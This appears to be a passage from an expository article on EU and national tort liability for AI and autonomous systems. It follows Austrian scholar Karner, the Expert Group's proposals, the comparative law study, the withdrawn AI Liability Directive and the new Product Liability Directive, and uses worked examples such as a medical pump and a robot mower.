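Producers would remain liable for defects, even those that appear only after the sale, as long as they still control updates. They could no longer rely on the development risk defence, which frees a producer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product came onto the market.

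The finding on helpers covers the same subject as Karner's fourth part. Under this finding, an operator who uses an autonomous machine in place of a human helper should be liable to the same extent as for the human. The members also proposed a test for whether the machine made a "mistake". Courts should first measure it against the standard for human helpers and, once machines outperform people, against comparable technology that the operator could be expected to use. The second step makes the rule stricter over time, because a machine that only matches human performance will no longer meet the standard.

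The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered legal personality for autonomous systems, the "e-person", unnecessary, since existing persons or bodies can and should answer for the harm. Wagner had warned that an e-person would allow the people behind the robot to pass the risk to others. If the robot is the only debtor and owns nothing, the victim receives no compensation. Lawmakers could require it to have assets or insurance, but someone would have to provide the money, and the law could make that person liable directly.

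### Logs and the burden of proof

The report covers proof in much more detail than Karner's short chapter, which has no separate part on it. The members started from the ordinary rule that victims must prove what caused their harm. A court could relax this rule after weighing several factors, such as how likely it is that the technology contributed to the harm and how far anyone can reconstruct what happened inside it.

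The Expert Group recommended that producers equip a technology with a recording function where such records are typically essential for establishing what went wrong, and where the cost and the effects on other people's rights are proportionate. If there is no log, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court should presume that the missing information would have supported the victim. The other side could rebut this presumption. An operator who has to pay because of it could recover the money from the producer who failed to install the recording function.

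Suppose a delivery robot and a pedestrian collide, and the only dispute is whether the robot stopped before the impact. The court can check the robot's log, but if there is none, the court assumes that the robot did not stop. This rule gives producers a reason to record even data that may be used against them.

Once it is clear that the technology caused the harm, the Expert Group's report recommends shifting the burden of proving fault or a defect if it would be disproportionately difficult or expensive for the victim to establish the required standard and show a breach of it. The burden should also shift if someone broke a safety rule, including one on cybersecurity, that was meant to prevent that kind of damage.

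The Expert Group justifies shifting the burden of proof by the difficulty of proof, whereas the Principles of European Tort Law justify it by the gravity of the danger. These reasons can lead to different results. Credit-scoring software endangers nobody's life but may be impossible for an outsider to understand, so the difficulty of proof could justify a shift where the danger would not. The reverse may be true of a falling crane, which is extremely dangerous but may leave plenty of evidence. The new criterion is the Group's, and it cannot be shown to be Karner's own.

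### A device in a hospital

In 2020 Karner published "Liability for Medical Robots and Autonomous Medical Devices", a 21-page essay in a volume in honour of Koziol. Medicine has no equivalent of the traffic statute. According to the University of Graz page, the rule for cars is clear, but it is an open question what applies when an AI system makes a wrong cancer diagnosis.

Suppose a hospital in Austria uses a pump that adjusts a patient's painkiller dose by itself. The pump raises the dose too far, and the patient stops breathing and suffers brain damage. The hospital bought a suitable model, trained its staff and maintained the pump as instructed.

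Under fault liability, the patient gets nothing from the hospital. The patient would have a claim if a nurse had ignored an alarm or if the hospital had used the pump on patients it was unsuitable for. The Expert Group's findings would help the patient prove such mistakes, but there is no mistake to prove if everyone was careful.

Under product liability the patient can sue the manufacturer, but has to show that the pump was defective. An overdose alone does not prove this, because even a good pump may occasionally get a dose wrong. If the pump learned its harmful behaviour in the hospital, the manufacturer will argue that the pump was not defective when it left the factory. The Group's proposals would largely remove this defence while the manufacturer controlled the updates, and could make the manufacturer prove that there was no defect. If one company supplied the pump and another its dosing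 software as part of a single commercial and technological unit, and the patient could not show which part had failed, both companies would be liable for the whole loss.

Strict liability would be the simplest claim, but Austria has no special statute for such pumps. It is also uncertain whether the Group's operator liability would help. The pump can cause significant harm, but it stands at one patient's bed, whereas the Group's example is a robot in a public space that may injure any passer-by. If operator liability did apply, the hospital might argue that the manufacturer should pay instead because it constantly updates the software and so has more control.

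The remaining basis for a claim is vicarious liability, under which a hospital that has agreed to treat a patient is liable for the people it uses to do so. If a nurse had carelessly set the same dose, the hospital would have to pay. Karner had annotated a decision in a case of this kind, about a hotelier's liability for a plumber's maintenance work after a legionella infection. On the prevailing view, as Wendehorst describes it, the rule does not extend to machines, so the patient would lose merely because the hospital had replaced the nurse with a pump. On the Group's view, the hospital is liable if the pump did worse than a careful nurse would have done or, later on, worse than comparable pumps.

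This is probably the patient's best claim, but it depends on the contract. Outside contracts, Austrian law generally makes people liable only for helpers who are unfit for the task or whom they know to be dangerous. A visitor run over by a hospital robot in the corridor might therefore gain much less from the same finding. Because the members wanted liability for machines to follow each country's existing rules on helpers, it would have the same gaps as those rules.

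### The objection from control

Wagner's analysis of control leads to a serious objection to operator liability. A company that runs self-driving taxis can clean the sensors, install updates and keep the cars off the road in snow, but only the producer can correct software that misjudges cyclists. Strict liability would make the company pay for mistakes it can neither foresee nor prevent.

Lohsse and colleagues reply that the operator created the increased risk by continuing to run the system, and benefits from it. More taxis on the road for more hours mean more accidents, even if none of the taxis is defective, and the operator decides the hours. Austrian law already makes a car's keeper liable for events beyond the keeper's control, such as brakes failing without warning. The operator can also insure against the risk, and the Expert Group considered compulsory insurance more suitable the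 more frequent or severe the potential harm.

This reply is convincing for taxis and delivery robots. It is weaker where the user does little more than switch the system on. The Group tried to address such cases by moving liability to a backend operator who has more control, but this brings back some of the uncertainty that strict liability is meant to avoid. The victim knows whose taxi it was, but not how the taxi company and the software firm divide control, and may sue the wrong one.

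Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, opposes the whole move away from fault. Casey, a lecturer at Stanford, was writing about American law, not the Expert Group, and thinks victims can be protected without drastic changes to conventional liability. The title plays on *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", a doctrine that lets courts infer carelessness from the accident. Robots record what they do, and Casey would use that data to make fault easier to establish. The Expert Group also wanted logs, which may well be enough where someone was careless. In the hospital case, however, a perfect log would show when the pump raised the dose and that nobody had done anything wrong.

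## The Commission's comparative study and the EU reforms, 2020–2026

The Expert Group's 2019 report did not bind the European Commission. In 2020 the Commission published a report on AI, safety and liability, which according to the Ada Lovelace Institute (2022) still left almost every approach open. In spring 2020 the Commission's justice department ordered a study of how existing tort law would deal with harm caused by AI. Karner and Koch wrote the part on Europe, and Mark Geistfeld, a tort lawyer at New York University, wrote the part on the United States.

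Geistfeld, Karner and Koch (2023), in *Comparative Law Study on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the Commission wanted the key points for selected countries and American states, not a complete survey. The Commission also told them to leave out national laws implementing the Product Liability Directive. Any gap in liability that the study finds therefore concerns claims against owners, users and operators, and the victim may still be able to sue the producer.

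The three finished their study in November 2020, but the book containing it only came out in November 2022, with a copyright date of 2023. The book, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Software* (Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues, 2023), also includes a study of software by Wendehorst and Yannic Duller. The European overview by Karner and Koch fills 112 pages and is by far the longest text on AI that Karner has worked on.

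### How national laws differ

The overview begins with the procedural side of causation, because two countries with identical liability rules can still decide a case differently. In Ireland a claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not, whereas a German judge has to be practically certain. A claimant who can show a sixty per cent chance that a drone's software caused the crash would therefore win in Ireland but lose in Germany. Karner and Koch also compare how courts ease the burden of proof and how they decide cases in which the cause remains uncertain.

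Geistfeld and colleagues distinguish countries where the victim normally has to prove fault, countries where the defendant generally has to disprove it, and countries where the burden varies by case. Karner had analysed the effect of such differences in 2009. They probably matter more with AI, because self-learning software is likely to cause more accidents that nobody can explain. The countries also judge careful conduct by different benchmarks, and there may be no settled practice to use as a benchmark for a new kind of machine.

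National rules on vicarious liability differ on whose conduct a person is liable for, what triggers the liability, and whether it matters that the helper was performing a contract. Karner had devoted a separate part of his short 2019 chapter to whether these rules extend by analogy to AI systems. The study covers the question in less than a page, probably because there was little existing law on it to compare.

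The widest differences concern strict liability. Some legal systems have separate statutes for particular dangers, some have a general clause, and some make people strictly liable for things in their keeping. Countries with separate statutes also differ over whether judges may extend them to similar dangers. Austrian courts do this but German courts refuse, so a victim in Austria may be compensated under strict liability even if no statute covers the machine that caused the harm.

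### A robot mower in three countries

The study tests these rules on self-driving vehicles, on autonomous lawnmowers and combine harvesters, and on drones. The mower shows the differences best.

Suppose a robot mower leaves its lawn through a gap in the hedge and cuts the foot of a child playing next door. The owner bought a suitable model, laid the boundary wire as instructed and had the machine serviced. Nobody can find out why it crossed the wire.

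In Germany, strict liability for motor vehicles does not cover a machine this slow, and there is no general clause on strict liability. The child therefore has to prove that the owner was careless, and the owner probably pays nothing.

Under the Czech Civil Code, when a thing causes damage by itself, whoever should have been supervising it has to pay unless they prove that they did not neglect proper supervision. A careful owner may therefore escape liability with an installation record and service invoices, but may have to pay without them.

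French law makes the custodian of a thing liable for the harm it causes, and proof of care is no defence. The owner would have to show force majeure or rely on the victim's conduct. Otherwise, the owner's best argument would be that someone who merely switches on a self-steering machine does not have custody of it, because custody in French law means use, direction and control. This is the same as Wagner's objection about control, and it could shift the claim towards the producer.

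So the same child would probably recover damages in France, might recover them in the Czech Republic, and would probably get nothing from the owner in Germany. Outcomes for cars vary less, because most European countries already have strict liability for them and EU law requires insurance. Even so, the study finds that countries differ on who is liable, whether the person in the car can claim, and what happens after hacking. For drones, national solutions range from special strict liability to no specific regime, and some countries apply their rules on aircraft or other means of transport.

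Combine harvesters are an intermediate case between the mower and the car. German traffic law exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h on level ground, so a victim's rights could depend on the harvester's top speed, even if it was moving slowly through a field when it hit them. In 2021 Germany lifted this exemption for vehicles operating with an approved autonomous driving function.

### The AI Liability Directive

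On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, one on AI liability and one to replace the Product Liability Directive. In the explanatory memorandum to the AI Liability Directive, it listed a comparative analysis of European tort laws among the studies it had used. The proposal would have left each country's concepts of fault and damage unchanged and harmonised only certain questions of proof. That choice is consistent with the study, which had shown how much the national concepts differed, but it cannot be called Karner and Koch's recommendation because their task was to describe the law. The Commission postponed strict liability for operators, the Expert Group's most far-reaching idea, to a review five years after the directive took effect.

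The proposal contained a duty to disclose evidence and a presumption of causation. For example, a woman might suspect that recruitment software, which the AI Act (the EU's safety law for AI) classes as high-risk, rejected her because of her sex. She would first ask the employer or the provider for the relevant records. If they refused, she could go to court with enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the judge could order them to disclose what was necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. If they disobeyed, the court would presume that they had breached their duty of care, though they could rebut this presumption.

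Suppose the records show that the provider trained the software on unsuitable data, in breach of a rule meant to prevent this sort of harm. She would also have to prove that the software's ranking led to her rejection. The hardest step would be linking the bad data to the bad ranking. If that link was reasonably likely, the court would presume it, and the provider would have to disprove it. The presumption would not apply if the provider showed that she could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. For AI systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

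The claim would still have rested on fault, so the presumption would have helped neither the patient with the painkiller pump nor the injured child in Germany.

Critics disagreed about whether the proposal went too far or not far enough. The think tank cep thought the presumption of causation would be very hard for a defendant to rebut. In examining the EU's power to legislate, it also doubted that the rules on disclosure and proof would have a positive effect. Table.Media's *AI liability* (2024) reports that a study by the European Parliament's research service found significant shortcomings in the Commission's impact assessment and recommended a wider directive.

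The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect Parliament and the member states to agree. It formally withdrew the proposal in October. Fault-based claims over AI therefore remain subject to the national rules that Karner and Koch compared five years earlier.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Parliament and the member states adopted the other proposal, the new Product Liability Directive, on 23 October 2024, and the states must apply it by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it is installed by the user, built into a device or accessed over the internet. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

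The change in timing is almost as important for AI. Under the 1985 directive, producers could generally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product into circulation. Under the new rules, they cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing security updates within their control. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that still controls the painkiller pump's software can therefore no longer defend itself against a software defect merely by showing that the defect was probably absent on delivery.

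Many of the failed proposal's evidence rules appear here too. A court can order a producer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the producer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect once the patient shows that one is likely. Lawmakers departed from the Expert Group's position by keeping the development risk defence, although states may exclude it in some circumstances.

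The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, a limit close to the one Austrian judges had drawn between shock and grief. Discrimination alone is not covered, so the rejected job applicant has no claim under the directive. The patient has a claim under it against the manufacturer, but not against the hospital. The EU has thus harmonised producer liability, which Wagner wanted to emphasise. Operator liability, to which Karner's starting point in traffic law leads, is still largely governed by national law.

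### Austria before the deadline

Germany's product liability act of 1989 needed so many changes that the government preferred to rewrite it as a whole, according to the bill published by the Bundestag. Wagner gave the parliamentary committee a written opinion on the bill. The Bundestag passed the act on 8 October 2026, the date Hausding (2026) had announced for the vote in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*.

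Austria was much later. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications consultant who also develops software, reports in the post *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Justice Ministry's draft reached Parliament on 23 October and that the consultation ended on 12 November. There was still no government bill on 4 December, five days before the deadline. The draft would entirely replace the 1988 act and apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

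Januschewsky advises developers to prepare as if the new law already applied, since the directive leaves Austria little room for choice. The delay could matter to a victim, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, and the act of 1988 defines a product as a tangible movable thing. Judges have to interpret the act in line with the directive as far as they can, but it is hard to interpret "tangible" to include a downloaded app. If they could not, the victim might have to claim against the Republic of Austria for failing to legislate in time. Karner published a paper on state liability for legislative wrongs in 2012.

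### Karner's assessment and the alternatives

Karner spoke about the reforms in Prague on 15 December 2022, eleven weeks after the Commission presented its two proposals. The invitation, Centrum právní komparatistiky's *Odpovědnost za autonomní systémy a umělá inteligence* (2022), calls AI an extraordinary challenge for tort law. It lists medical robots and AI diagnosis first and describes automated vehicles and drones as similarly serious. Karner was to discuss how far existing law could cope and what changes it needed, particularly in the rules on helpers, strict liability and product liability.

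The reforms look modest compared with that list. The AI Liability Directive would have changed none of the three areas, since it dealt with proof in fault-based claims, and the new Product Liability Directive changes one. This does not show that Karner rejected the proposals, and improving proof may be worthwhile even if the larger gaps remain.

An article on the same theme appeared in a Czech lawyers' journal in December 2023, translated by Luboš Tichý, and in Italian the following year. Its title, which refers to existing rules, EU reform proposals and the need for innovative concepts, resembles that of his 2019 chapter. In *Responsabilità civile e sistemi autonomi*, Karner (2024) discusses both proposals and the AI Act and considers how far technical progress really requires legal innovation. In the abstract, he most firmly rejects the electronic person, which the Expert Group also opposed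 and the Commission had not proposed. He also presented the subject in Milan on 5 March 2024. Christandl was one of the professors who discussed it with him there, according to Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore's *Liability for autonomous systems* (2024).

Andrea Bertolini, who directs a European centre on the regulation of robotics and AI, wanted the EU to do much more. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, he proposed strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. A uniform rule would keep member states from adopting different rules. According to CADE's summary of the study, *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*, he considered existing law, including the new Product Liability Directive, inadequate for systems this complex, opaque and autonomous.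 He urged the Commission to strengthen its AI liability proposal instead of dropping it.

His proposal to make a single operator liable would solve a problem the Expert Group had left open. The law would name one defendant, so a person injured by a robotaxi would know whom to sue, and that defendant could then recover money from the other firm. Limiting strict liability to high-risk systems is harder to defend. If lawmakers borrowed the AI Act's categories, they would include recruitment software, which injures nobody physically, and probably leave out the robot mower. The AI Act sorts systems for regulation, and its categories need not match the dangers that justify strict liability.

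One can also argue for leaving the rest to existing law. Most countries already make somebody strictly liable for car accidents, courts have yet to test the new Product Liability Directive, and judges can adapt the standard of care to new machines faster than the EU can agree on a text. Lohsse and colleagues thought in 2019 that careful adjustments to the traditional forms of liability would probably be enough. This argument is persuasive for cars but less so for mowers and pumps, where there may be neither a strict liability statute nor a careless person, and where German courts would not extend a related statute to cover them. Courts can also develop the law only if victims sue, and the Expert Group worried that lawsuits over AI would be too expensive for victims.

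Younger scholars at ETL have concentrated on the revised Product Liability Directive, which did pass. David Messner-Kreuzbauer held a symposium on it in Vienna on 12 June 2025 and edited the resulting 344-page book, announced in April 2026 in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *The Revised Product Liability Directive* (2026). The contributors ask, for example, whether the directive deals adequately with AI and how far services and information count as products. At the symposium, Mayrhofer spoke on whether the law was abandoning the "factory gate principle", which ties the producer's liability to the moment of sale. Messner-Kreuzbauer's talk was subtitled "Missed Opportunities and the Courts' Heavy Responsibility". The Academy describes the directive as a considerable improvement that still leaves many fundamental questions open. Karner was not among the seven speakers, and these judgements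 are not his.

Messner-Kreuzbauer had also written about the AI Liability Directive. His page at the Austrian Academy of Sciences lists "Taming AI Through Presumptions", a 2024 article with Julian Pehm. In the subtitle, they ask whether presumptions are a softer approach to harmonisation.

AI takes up only a small part of Karner's writing. In his list of December 2025, six of 204 entries mention AI, robots or autonomous systems in the title. Three of those are the 2023 book and his two contributions to it. The most recent of the six is the article based on the Prague theme, with its Czech and Italian versions counted as one entry. Later entries cover his older subjects, with pieces on the burden of proof, trees along avenues and the shock of losing one's closest friend.
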